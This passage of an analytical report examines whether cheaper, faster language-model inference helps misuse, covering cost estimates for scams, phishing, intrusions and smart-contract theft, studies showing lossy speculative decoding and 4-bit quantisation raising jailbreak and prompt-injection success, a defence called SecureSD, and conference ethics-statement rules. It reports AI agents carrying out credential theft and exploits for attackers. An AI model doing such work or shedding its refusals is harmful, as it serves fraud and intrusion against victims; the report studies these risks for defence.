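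But two finds are too few to estimate the average cost per find precisely. It could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000, so the search could be either very profitable or too expensive to be worthwhile. Attackers also compete for the same money. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000, so a later attacker would have found nothing left to take, even with cheaper tokens.

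A developer can also check a new contract with the same search for $1.22, while an attacker has to search more than a thousand contracts to find one with a flaw. This helps only if the developer runs the search, and many contracts have no one maintaining them. Xiao and colleagues couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one flawed contract and got no reply from the developer of the other.

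Better models cut costs at least as quickly as a large speedup would be expected to. Across four generations of Claude, the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft fell by 70%. Xiao and colleagues calculate that an attacker could therefore carry out 3.4 times as many thefts for the same money as six months earlier. Anthropic has since tested a newer model, Mythos Preview, on an updated version of the same benchmark, where it outperformed every other model tested. The 2025 figure for cost per find is probably out of date.

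### Attackers who don't pay

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intrusions from December 2025 to August 2026. Lone criminals attacked many organisations at once, which a year earlier would have taken a team of skilled people. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. The savings came from replacing skilled labour with a model. Anthropic doesn't report how much, if anything, cheaper tokens contributed.

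Some of these attackers paid nothing for their tokens. One group stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Google's analysts describe people who open one free trial account after another to get around usage limits. Attackers may go to this trouble because price matters a great deal to them, but stolen and disposable accounts also hide the user's identity, which a criminal would want even if tokens were free. Either way, a price cut saves these attackers nothing, though a faster model could help them do more before someone notices.

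Latency may matter more than price in some intrusions. In one case an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group had agents rebuild its software whenever security products detected it, so a faster model could help the group resume sooner. But agents also wait for networks and other programs, and Anthropic doesn't say how much time the agents in these attacks spent generating text.

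### Bulk content

Generation can also make up most of the cost of running a website that nobody edits and that exists only to collect advertising money or repeat propaganda. At six cents an article, 100 articles a day cost $180 a month. Assuming, for illustration, that hosting and other expenses come to $50 a month, generation makes up 78% of the total. With an open-weight model at a tenth of the price, it makes up 26%. A threefold price cut would let the owner publish far more, but people would not necessarily read it.

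In music, by comparison, the streaming service Deezer reports that AI-generated tracks are a large part of its uploads but only a small part of listening. Much of that listening is fraudulent, typically meaning someone had software play the tracks to collect royalties.

Human audiences' limited attention doesn't restrain this kind of fraud, because the audience is also a machine. Something similar may happen with propaganda. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading AI tools and found that they repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites 33% of the time. If publishing more articles makes a chatbot more likely to pick up a claim, cheap text can do harm even on websites with hardly any visitors. The audit did not test whether the number of articles affected how often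 the tools repeated the claims.

### Estimated effect of a threefold price cut

None of these studies measured misuse of the same model before and after a price cut. AI companies could do so, since they know when they changed their prices and how many accounts they banned for fraud or hacking. They would have to allow for changes in their ability to detect misuse. Until someone does this, the effect can only be estimated. The estimates below assume that attackers pay for their tokens and don't change how they work.

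| Kind of misuse | Generation share (estimate) | Other limiting costs | Expected effect of a threefold price cut (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation with staff | 0.3–16% | Wages, accounts with real followers | Total cost falls by 0.2–11%, with little change in reach |
| Automated spear phishing | 28% at Russian wages, 6% at American wages, 80% with no labour | Domains, building the tool, turning clicks into money | Cost per email falls by 19%, 4% or 53%; profit per email rises by about 2% at Russian wages |
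| Romance scam with staff | About 5% | Wages, advertising, collecting the money | Total cost falls by about 4% |
| Intrusion into a company network | 1–41%, depending on the model | Skilled labour, servers, selling or ransoming the data | Total cost falls by 1–27%, or the attacker can afford longer attempts |
| Theft from smart contracts | Close to 100% | Few contracts worth robbing, rival thieves | Cost per theft falls by about two thirds, and smaller contracts become worth robbing |
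| Bulk websites without staff | 26–78% | Hosting, getting readers or advertising income | Total cost falls by 18–52%, with more pages but few additional readers |

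## Whether the faster model keeps its safeguards, and who gets the speed

A speedup can lower the price of text, but if it is lossy, the faster model may also refuse fewer harmful requests than the original did. People also benefit unequally from the speed, depending on who runs the model, what language they use and how quickly they need a reply.

### Loosening the test

Lossy speculative decoding keeps some of the draft model's tokens that the lossless test would reject. This saves time but makes the output more like what the draft model would write alone.

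That can weaken safeguards, because small models often refuse much less. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 8B withstood 89.5% of jailbreak attempts, while its 0.6B draft model withstood 19.5%.

How much the draft model influences the reply depends on the rule for accepting its words. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can open with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the draft model gives "Sure" a probability of 60%. The table shows how often the reply would open with "Sure" if the large model gave that word a probability of 5% or 0.1%.

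| Rule for accepting a drafted token | Large model gives "Sure" 5% | Large model gives "Sure" 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless test | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiply the ratio of the two models' probabilities by 4 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Add 0.25 to the acceptance probability | 20% | 15% |
| Aim for an even mixture of the two models | 32.5% | 30% |
| Accept any token at least 5% as likely as the large model's favourite | 60% | 0% |

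The "lenience" rule multiplies the ratio by 4, which caps each token's probability at four times what the large model gives it, so a model that is nearly certain to refuse still nearly always refuses. Adding a constant or mixing the two models sets no such cap. The last rule does not use the large model's probabilities once a token is on the permitted list, so a small change in either model can reverse the outcome.

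*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) sorts published methods into families like these and shows that the cap also affects ordinary quality. With Qwen2.5 72B as the large model and a 0.5B draft model, versions of the rule without a cap solved 50% to 66% of a set of programming problems, depending on the setting. Versions with the cap solved 75% to 76%, about as many as lossless decoding, but accepted far fewer tokens per pass.

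Rules based on a permitted list reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. One of them lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points on school mathematics and by 6.67 points on competition mathematics. Another was tested on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B and EAGLE-3, a newer version of the EAGLE method. Compared with a strict test that used the same permitted list, it raised speed from 140 to 163 tokens a second but lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 69.8%. A developer who checks a lossy method only on easy problems could therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy.

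Some methods train a separate judge to decide which rejected tokens are harmless enough to keep. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* reports good results for a judge trained mainly on mathematics, but a judge trained mainly on programming did worse on all four test sets, including the programming one. Neither judge was trained on refusals, and none of the experiments used harmful requests, so it would be unwise to assume that such a judge can identify the tokens a refusal depends on.

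### Attacks on lossy speculative decoding

Zhang and colleagues did test harmful requests. They ran six lossy methods on two pairs of models, Qwen3 (0.6B and 8B) and Llama 3 (1B and 8B), at settings from cautious to aggressive. They used 200 jailbreak attempts and 200 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that the model has to process. For comparison, they also used 164 programming problems and 200 school mathematics problems.

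They report results as the fraction of the gap between the draft model and the large model that each method preserves. Converted back into ordinary percentages, the averages over the six methods are:

| | Qwen3 8B alone | Qwen3 with lossy decoding | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Llama 3.1 with lossy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 10.5% | 26% | 8.5% | 34% |
| Prompt injections that succeed | 18% | 42% | 17% | 36% |
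| Programming problems solved | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 93% | 90% | 82% | 79% |

Some of this could be noise. Lossless decoding shouldn't change how often attacks succeed, yet with Llama it raised the share of successful jailbreaks from 8.5% to about 16%, presumably because of rounding. The increase under lossy decoding was more than three times as large. The averages also include aggressive settings that a careful provider would avoid. But resistance to attacks often began to fall when the software accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, while scores on ordinary tasks often held up until about 70%. Between those points, a provider who checks only ordinary tasks would miss the drop in resistance.

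On the jailbreak prompts, lossy decoding ran the Qwen3 pair 1.54 times as fast as normal, and 2.5 times as many attempts succeeded, so an attacker would get about 3.8 times as many successes an hour. Lossless decoding was only 1.05 times as fast as normal on the same prompts, presumably because the draft model kept proposing compliant tokens where the large model refused, and the software had to discard them.

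On ordinary tasks, the lossy methods were at most 7% faster on average than lossless decoding, so a provider using models of these sizes would give up a good deal of safety for very little speed. The case for lossy decoding may be better with larger models. With Llama 3.3 70B, the lossy methods ran nearly four times as fast as normal decoding on programming and mathematics, but there is no lossless figure to compare this with. Resistance to jailbreaks was only 57% of the way from the draft model's level to the large model's.

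Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between attacks and ordinary tasks with a bound. Let D(t) be the most that the lossy rule can shift the probabilities of the token at position t, and let I(t) be the most that the choice of that token can change the expected score on the task. The total change in the score is then at most

D(1) × I(1) + D(2) × I(2) + … + D(T) × I(T),

where T is the length of the reply. They estimated both quantities and found that D is largest for the first few tokens. For attacks, I is largest there too, since a reply that opens by agreeing usually goes on to comply. For mathematics and programming, a mistake can do damage anywhere, so I is spread more evenly over the reply.

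This suggests a defence that sacrifices little speed, called SecureSD, which applies the lossless test to the first few tokens and the lossy test to the rest. With Qwen3, protecting just the first token brought resistance to jailbreaks back to the large model's level. Llama needed four protected tokens, which reduced its speedup on those prompts by only 0.008. Neither model pair fully regained its resistance to prompt injections, even with eight protected tokens.

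An attacker who knows about the defence might try to delay the harmful part of the reply until after the protected tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 12 protected tokens. Qwen3 withstood 60.5% of these attacks with the defence and 41.5% without it, compared with 62.5% for the large model alone. The strict opening seems to make the draft model's later suggestions unlikely continuations of the reply, so the software rejects more of them.

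The defence protects people only if whoever runs the model wants it to refuse. A provider of a hosted model can switch the defence on for all users. Someone who runs an open-weight model to misuse it has no reason to use the defence, but that person doesn't need lossy decoding to get around the safeguards.

### Quantised models

Unlike lossy speculative decoding, quantisation (rounding the model's weights) doesn't add a second model with weaker safety training, so there is less reason to expect safeguards to change in a particular direction. Measurements haven't shown a consistent direction either.

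*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports some of the largest losses of safeguards. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 copies quantised to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of the text stayed the same or improved. In the worst case, a developer who checked only quality would have approved a copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had lost most of its refusals. Formats with five to eight bits changed the refusal rate by less than three percentage points, as did Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for running models at home.

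Other studies found smaller or mixed effects. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters:

- Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.
- Qwen2.5-3B became less cautious, but only when Kaya forced it to begin its reply by agreeing. Harmful continuations then rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an automated judge. Human labels gave a larger increase, with a wide margin of error.
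- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya also tested random changes to the weights that were as large as the rounding errors. These moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the rounding errors reversed their effect. So the change depends on exactly how a format rounds a model's weights, which would explain why studies of different models and formats disagree. Kaya counts *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) among the studies that found little change at 4 bits or, in some models, more refusals.

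Comparing responses prompt by prompt can also make quantisation look more harmful than it is. Even 8-bit copies, which were no more or less harmful overall than the original, had different results on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. A quantised model will therefore answer some prompts that the original refused, even if it refuses just as many that the original answered.

*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that, for models that reason before answering, quantisation changed safety less than two other ways of saving memory. Heavy compression of the model's cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, made the models appear much safer because they lost much of their ability to reason, so they tried to comply and failed. They didn't refuse more often. An attacker would gain nothing from such a model, but its developer shouldn't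 conclude that its safeguards have improved.

Software can also store the cache in fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. One model lost 15.2% of its refusals while a standard measure of text quality barely changed. Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of a set of harmful requests at full precision and 71.6% at 3 bits, but only 13.4% at 2 bits. At 8 bits, every model with a listed refusal rate stayed within two percentage points of its original rate.

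Mild quantisation therefore seems fairly safe, but 4-bit copies should each be tested. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) adds that most studies have tested models only in English.

It is less clear how much misuse increases when a model stops refusing harmful requests. Kaya points out that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. The people most affected are casual users who download a popular 4-bit copy, ask it for something harmful and would not know how to get around a refusal, and ordinary users whose software becomes easier to hijack.

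### Hosted and open-weight models

The provider of a hosted model decides who gets a speedup and at what price. It can also limit usage by new accounts, watch for fraud, and switch off a method that turns out to weaken refusals.

None of this is possible once an open-weight model and the software for running it are public. Zhang and colleagues note that several widely used programs for serving models already support speculative decoding, including lossy versions. Once users have installed an update, nobody can withdraw the speedup. Companies that host open-weight models are an intermediate case. They can monitor their customers, but a customer they reject can go to a competitor or rent a machine.

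Providers of closed models can control who gets a speedup, but that control matters less if open-weight models are nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one about six months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A provider that withholds a speedup from customers it finds suspicious therefore delays them by some months, unless they need the very best model. The delay is longer for someone with a single consumer graphics card, which can't hold the largest open-weight models.

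Quantisation matters most for these users. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 16-bit version needs a data-centre chip or several consumer cards, while the 4-bit version fits on one good consumer card. Quantisation therefore lets someone who owns only that card run the model on it. This is a larger effect than a lower price per token, though the same person could have rented a bigger machine for a few dollars an hour.

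Speculative decoding helps most when a machine handles few requests at once, because its gains usually shrink on a busy machine. A spammer who fills a rented chip with bulk work may gain little and must also fit the draft model in memory, while a criminal who runs one live conversation on a home computer gets nearly the full speedup.

### Uneven speedups

Even on the same machine, speculative decoding speeds up text generation more in some languages than in others, because small models predict the large model's output less accurately in languages that were rare in their training data.

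In *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025) measured how the speedup varies by language. With two versions of GPT-2, the software accepted 62.5% of drafted tokens in English and 54.5% in Japanese. If the draft model writes four tokens at a time, that is about 2.4 tokens per pass in English and 2.1 in Japanese. The gaps were much wider with newer models on a large set of mathematics problems, where the speedup for Telugu was 60% lower than for English.

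They also prove why this happens. Let e be the large model's average error on a language (the share of probability it puts on the wrong tokens), and let d be the draft model's. If the large model is at least as good as the draft model, the acceptance rate lies within e of 1 − d. When e is small, the speedup therefore depends almost entirely on the draft model's error. Training the draft model further, with extra weight on the slow languages, reduced their measure of unfairness by 12% on average.

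*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (Paudel, Ginn and colleagues, 2026) tested nine languages with little training data, including Yoruba, Quechua and Nepali. The calculated speedup was barely above 1x for most of them with a pair of Qwen 3.5 models. It was generally around or below 1x with a pair of Llama 3.2 models, because the draft model was a third of the size of the large one and took too long to run. Speakers of these languages often wait longer already, since the same sentence takes more tokens.

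The gains to criminals are presumably just as uneven. Someone who writes phishing emails in English, or has an agent write attack code, gets more from speculative decoding than someone who runs a scam in Yoruba. An average speedup measured on English text and code therefore overstates how much the method helps fraud in many other languages. Honest users' gains are uneven in the same way, so the pattern doesn't favour attackers as a group.

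Lossy decoding may narrow the gap in speed but lower the quality of the output. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, the rule that lowered mathematics scores by six points also lowered accuracy on a set of multilingual questions from 36.7% to 27.9%. A poor draft model reduces quality more when the software stops checking it strictly.

### Live conversation

Lower latency could make a scam that depends on a live phone conversation workable, even if the price per token stayed the same. People on the phone usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, and a long silence before every reply can make a victim suspicious. A faster model could shorten that silence.

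Suppose the longest acceptable pause is P seconds. The system needs F seconds to recognise the victim's speech, read it and start producing sound, and the model writes v tokens a second. Before it has to speak, the model can write at most

(P − F) × v

tokens. With an illustrative pause of one second and half a second for the fixed steps, a model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 25 tokens in time. That is enough for a short opening phrase, and the software can generate the rest while the victim listens. At triple the speed it can write 75, which leaves room for a little reasoning about what to say.

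So a speedup wouldn't decide whether the call works here, but it would let the scammer use a larger model, or one that thinks briefly first. Faster writing can't fix the delay if F is longer than P, and speculative decoding doesn't shorten the time the model takes to read. If the model needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning per reply, tripling its speed cuts the wait from 20 seconds to about 7, which is still far too long. Scammers can also hide a pause by having the software say it is checking an account, as call-centre workers do.

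Once the voice has started speaking, a faster model makes no difference, because people speak at only about 150 words a minute, or three to four tokens a second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second is already more than ten times as fast.

Someone with a home computer can reach these speeds too. If a consumer graphics card moves 1,800 gigabytes a second and the quantised model fills 16 gigabytes, memory bandwidth limits generation to about 110 tokens a second. In the example, that allows 55 tokens before the model has to speak. Speculative decoding might double that, since the machine handles only one call.

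Token prices are a small obstacle by comparison. Suppose that in a ten-minute call with 30 replies, the model writes a total of 1,000 tokens, reads a total of 3,000 new ones, and rereads an average of 2,000 earlier ones before each reply. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, with the discount for reread text, this costs about 14 cents, not counting speech recognition and speech synthesis. If a fast mode doubled every rate, the call would cost 28 cents. Ten minutes of a worker's time at $5.47 an hour costs 91 cents. A scammer who needs quick replies can pay extra for them and still spend less than on a person, provided the company that sells the fast mode doesn't notice what the calls are for.

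Written chat is different, because nobody expects an instant answer. A person who types 40 words a minute needs 45 seconds for a 30-word message, and a model can write it in about one second. A scammer who wants to pass for human has to delay the model's replies, so a faster model offers no advantage in any single conversation.

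## How conferences came to ask for ethics statements, and what they say about speedups

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at a few large annual conferences, whose rules strongly influence whether a paper mentions misuse. These rules are recent. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require a discussion of social consequences in 2020 and changed the requirement a year later. Other conferences have their own versions, and it is unclear under any of these rules whether a paper on faster text generation has to discuss misuse.

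### The 2018 proposal

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted in March 2018, complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and ignored its harms. It compared them to medical researchers who write about what a treatment does well and leave out its side effects. It proposed that peer reviewers, the researchers who advise a conference on which papers to accept, should require authors to consider all reasonable impacts, "both positive and negative", and to support their claims with references.

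They suggested starting with press coverage to decide which harms an author could reasonably be expected to discuss. If the media had reported widely on a harm relevant to a paper, its authors should address it. For example, a paper on generative models would have to discuss the effects on democratic debate and privacy. The same test would cover faster text generation today, since AI-written scams and propaganda are widely reported. Authors would also need evidence, so it wouldn't be enough to say that criminals could misuse the method.

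Hecht and colleagues wanted papers that do more harm than good to describe technologies or policies that could reduce the harm, but they did not want conferences to reject papers on those grounds. They were stricter about public money, and advised reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals that would probably do harm overall. They also thought that researchers who kept choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get jobs and promotions.

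### The NeurIPS requirement of 2020

NeurIPS announced its requirement in early 2020. Ofer (2020) posted the news on the online forum LessWrong on 24 February, in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. An early commenter found the idea promising but warned that it could fail without guidance.

NeurIPS now required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, including its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, explain that reviewers had to check whether the section was adequate, but that NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because the section was poor. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

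NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review. Reviewers could flag a paper, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. That year the advisers received 13 of more than 9,000 submissions. NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data.

Prunkl and colleagues contrast the requirement with review by university ethics boards and funding bodies, which usually look at a project before it starts. A conference sees the research once it is finished, so a speedup method already works by the time its authors write about misuse. They may also have posted the paper online, which NeurIPS allows before or during review, and in that case even a rejection on ethical grounds wouldn't keep the method from anyone.

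### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, had 4,337 words. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its analysis of misuse, fairness and energy use.

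To find out how many authors had declined to write a real statement, Ashurst and colleagues counted everything over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They classed 185 papers as opting out, though 45 of those were close calls. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
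| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

"Optimization" here presumably means mostly the mathematics of training, so these figures don't show what researchers did in papers on faster inference. The 35 papers on language processing had longer statements than most, averaging 223 words even without the GPT-3 paper.

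Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a medical use without calling it positive. Their word counts also suggest that deliberate misuse was not a leading concern. "Malicious" appeared 113 times, compared with 403 for "privacy". At most 6% of the statements therefore used the word "malicious", although others may have described misuse in different terms.

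They also cite another team's closer reading of 300 of the statements. Of these, 24% mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, and 10% the environment. Some authors left out negative consequences or wrote that there were none.

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had written their broader impact statements. They advertised an anonymous survey on mailing lists and social media and got 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper. Most had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 of the 37 had written it without help from outside the team. More than three quarters believed reviewers had not considered it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The sample was small and self-selected, so the survey can't show how common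 that attitude was.

When asked what would have helped, 92% of respondents wanted examples of good statements. One respondent predicted that the statements would become a formality once authors could look at those from earlier years. Examples could help authors and still have this effect, because good ones are easy to copy.

### Objections and replies

Predicting how people will use research is hard, especially when a technique has many possible uses. Prunkl and colleagues point out that even social scientists and ethicists who specialise in such predictions find them difficult. Hecht and colleagues argued in 2018 that authors already make predictions whenever they claim that their work will benefit society, so they can try to foresee harmful uses too. For faster inference, the kinds of misuse are easy to foresee because people already misuse the same models at ordinary speed, but the amount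 of extra misuse is much harder to predict.

Computer scientists may also lack the training to assess the risks of their work. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British trial in which nanoscientists applying for a grant had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

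Researchers who develop a speedup may not know what a fraud ring spends on wages and advertising, but they do know whether the method is lossless, how much it saves and on what hardware, and they can test whether the faster model still refuses harmful requests. Prunkl and colleagues argue more generally that researchers know their own methods' uses and technical limits better than outsiders do, so they can use a statement to point out risks that nobody else would have noticed.

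Authors may also have little reason to be frank. A careful statement takes time that could go into the research, and an employer may not want its staff to publicise the risks of its products. In 2020, 39% of the accepted papers had at least one author from industry. Companies that sell access to models save money when inference improves, so pressure from employers could be stronger for speedups than for most topics.

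Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in stock sentences. They discouraged this but thought even stock sentences would be better than saying nothing, which was then normal. Prunkl and colleagues are more concerned that shallow statements could give readers a false sense of security or lead researchers to treat ethics as a formality to complete at the end. They recommend that conferences explain the purpose of the requirement, provide examples, involve outside experts and perhaps award prizes. They also warn that very detailed instructions could lead to stock answers.

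The evidence from 2020 partly supports both sides. Most statements were short, but three quarters of the theory papers included one even though their authors could easily have declined. Ashurst and colleagues think a single year with little official guidance was too short a trial to judge the idea, and NeurIPS didn't repeat it.

### From statement to checklist

The four organisers of the 2021 programme replaced the separate section with a checklist, for reasons given in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). Authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The organisers also wanted authors to think about these matters while writing, so they built the checklist into the paper template. The checklist covers reproducibility and limitations as well as harm to society.

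Authors could now discuss harms wherever it suited the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, unlike in 2020. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room. Ashurst and colleagues observed that authors could fill the extra page with something else, and that the change would make it harder to study what authors write about harms, since the discussion no longer had its own heading.

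NeurIPS continued its ethics review in 2021. Reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications or impact, the largest of the seven categories that NeurIPS reported, followed by 51 for privacy and security. At NAACL, a conference on language processing, reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to the ethics committee that year. This count is not comparable with the 13 papers forwarded at NeurIPS in 2020, because NeurIPS had forwarded only papers with strong technical reviews, while the NAACL committee chairs had to begin by removing papers that reviewers had flagged for no good reason.

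The checklist soon spread to other conferences. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, based its own version largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* includes a question about whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work. At first, only the people involved in reviewing saw the answers. The organisers announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that they would publish the answers with accepted papers, starting with that year's EMNLP conference. They hoped that authors would think harder about answers that everyone could read.

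### The current rules

ICML still uses a form close to the one that NeurIPS dropped. Every paper for ICML 2026 needed an impact statement in its own section, and the organisers linked to a 2020 guide meant for NeurIPS for advice on writing it. But they also supplied a stock statement that authors could copy word for word. In it, authors declare that they aim to advance machine learning and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

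The ICLR conference leaves more to authors. For its 2027 meeting, it recommends an ethics statement of up to a page if authors feel their paper raises questions under its code of ethics, and tells other authors they don't need one. It does require every paper to include a statement on the use of AI tools.

NeurIPS has tightened its checklist rules since 2021, when it only encouraged authors to include the checklist in the published version of an accepted paper. In 2026 it rejects submissions that leave the checklist out and publishes the checklist with every paper. Authors do not need to write a separate section on broader impact.

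| Conference | What every author must provide | The least an author can write about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist, which NeurIPS publishes with the paper | "No" or "N/A", with a reason in one or two sentences |
| ICML 2026 | An impact statement in its own section | The stock statement |
| ICLR 2027 | Agreement to the code of ethics and a statement on AI use | Nothing |
| ACL Rolling Review | A checklist, published with accepted papers since EMNLP 2025 | "No", with a reason |

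An ICML paper that uses the stock statement and an ICLR paper that doesn't mention misuse both follow their conference's instructions, so they are weak evidence of what their authors believe.

None of the four normally penalises authors for being candid or brief. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms, and says that answering "No" or "N/A" is generally not a reason to reject a paper. At NeurIPS and ICML, ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper, but only the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. ICML warns that the impact statement will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper, so authors take a risk if they copy the stock statement into a paper with an obvious danger.

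### The two deepfake examples

The most specific guidance on speedups is in the NeurIPS checklist, under the question about positive and negative effects on society. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research without a particular application. If there is "a direct path to any negative applications", however, authors should point it out. Two examples follow, both about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people:

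- An author who improves the quality of generative models can legitimately mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation.
- An author who presents "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not mention that it could help people "to train models that generate Deepfakes faster".

In the second example, "faster" could mean that people train the models sooner or that the finished models produce deepfakes more quickly. The first reading is more natural, because optimisation algorithms are mainly tools for training. On either reading, NeurIPS excuses the author because the algorithm is generic, so the example doesn't show that every method which makes generation faster is exempt.

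Speculative decoding falls somewhere between the two examples. Like the optimisation algorithm, it speeds up a process without improving the results, at least in its lossless form. It also works for every kind of text, most of it harmless. But an optimisation algorithm can train a network to recognise tumours or predict the weather, while speculative decoding is useful only for generating output. It also takes fewer steps to misuse. Someone who wants to use a new training algorithm for fraud must first train a model, which takes data, skill and money. A new decoding method works on a model that can already write scams, and may need only a software update.

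Other speedups vary in how generic they are. Quantisation works on almost any neural network, including ones that only sort images, which makes it about as generic as the optimisation algorithm. But in Kadadekar's tests, one 4-bit format removed most of a model's refusals, and a format that does this has a direct path to harmful output. The path is clearer still for a lossy form of speculative decoding that lets through more jailbreaks. A method that makes a video generator several times faster also lets people make deepfakes faster, so its author would have trouble calling it generic.

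So a researcher who develops a lossless method could reasonably mention misuse or leave it out, and NeurIPS doesn't explain further what it means by "direct". The argument for mentioning misuse is stronger if the method changes what the model writes or makes a previously unaffordable attack affordable.

On the checklist, "N/A" means that the work has no effect on society at all. That is a much stronger claim than saying that the work has no direct path to misuse, and it is hard to reconcile with promises of cheaper and greener AI for everyone in the introduction. An author who describes only those benefits should strictly answer "No", because the question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects. "No" is acceptable with a reason, for example that the method is lossless and applies to all uses of a model alike.

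### Efficiency as a remedy

The same part of the checklist suggests ways to reduce harm, including releasing models only to approved users, monitoring for misuse, publishing defences along with attacks, and "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML". An author could therefore describe a speedup itself as a way to reduce harm.

NeurIPS doesn't explain which harm greater efficiency is meant to reduce, but an older list of harms suggests it was the environmental impact of training huge models. Beygelzimer and colleagues gave that example when they introduced the checklist in 2021, and ACL Rolling Review still gives it, with nearly the same list of remedies. Greater efficiency is an obvious remedy for energy use, as greater accessibility is for a technology that only rich organisations can afford. The 2026 NeurIPS checklist still lists efficiency as a remedy but no longer mentions the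 environment among its examples of harm, so a reader could easily think efficiency is meant to reduce disinformation or surveillance.

A speedup might count as a mitigation if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, but an author would have to argue for that. Gated release and monitoring restrict what misusers can do, whereas misusers can also use a speedup in public software. Even the environmental benefit is uncertain. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS asks authors to consider whether their research could harm the environment by "increasing societal consumption", and faster inference would do that if people responded by generating much more text.

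### Fraud, and risks that authors can leave out

The code of ethics has no exemption for generic methods. Under deception and harassment, researchers should say whether their approach could "facilitate deceptive interactions" that lead to theft or fraud, or help someone impersonate public figures and influence politics. Under safety, they should consider foreseeable misuse that could injure people. Read literally, the passage on deception covers nearly every speedup for language models, since scammers can use it too.

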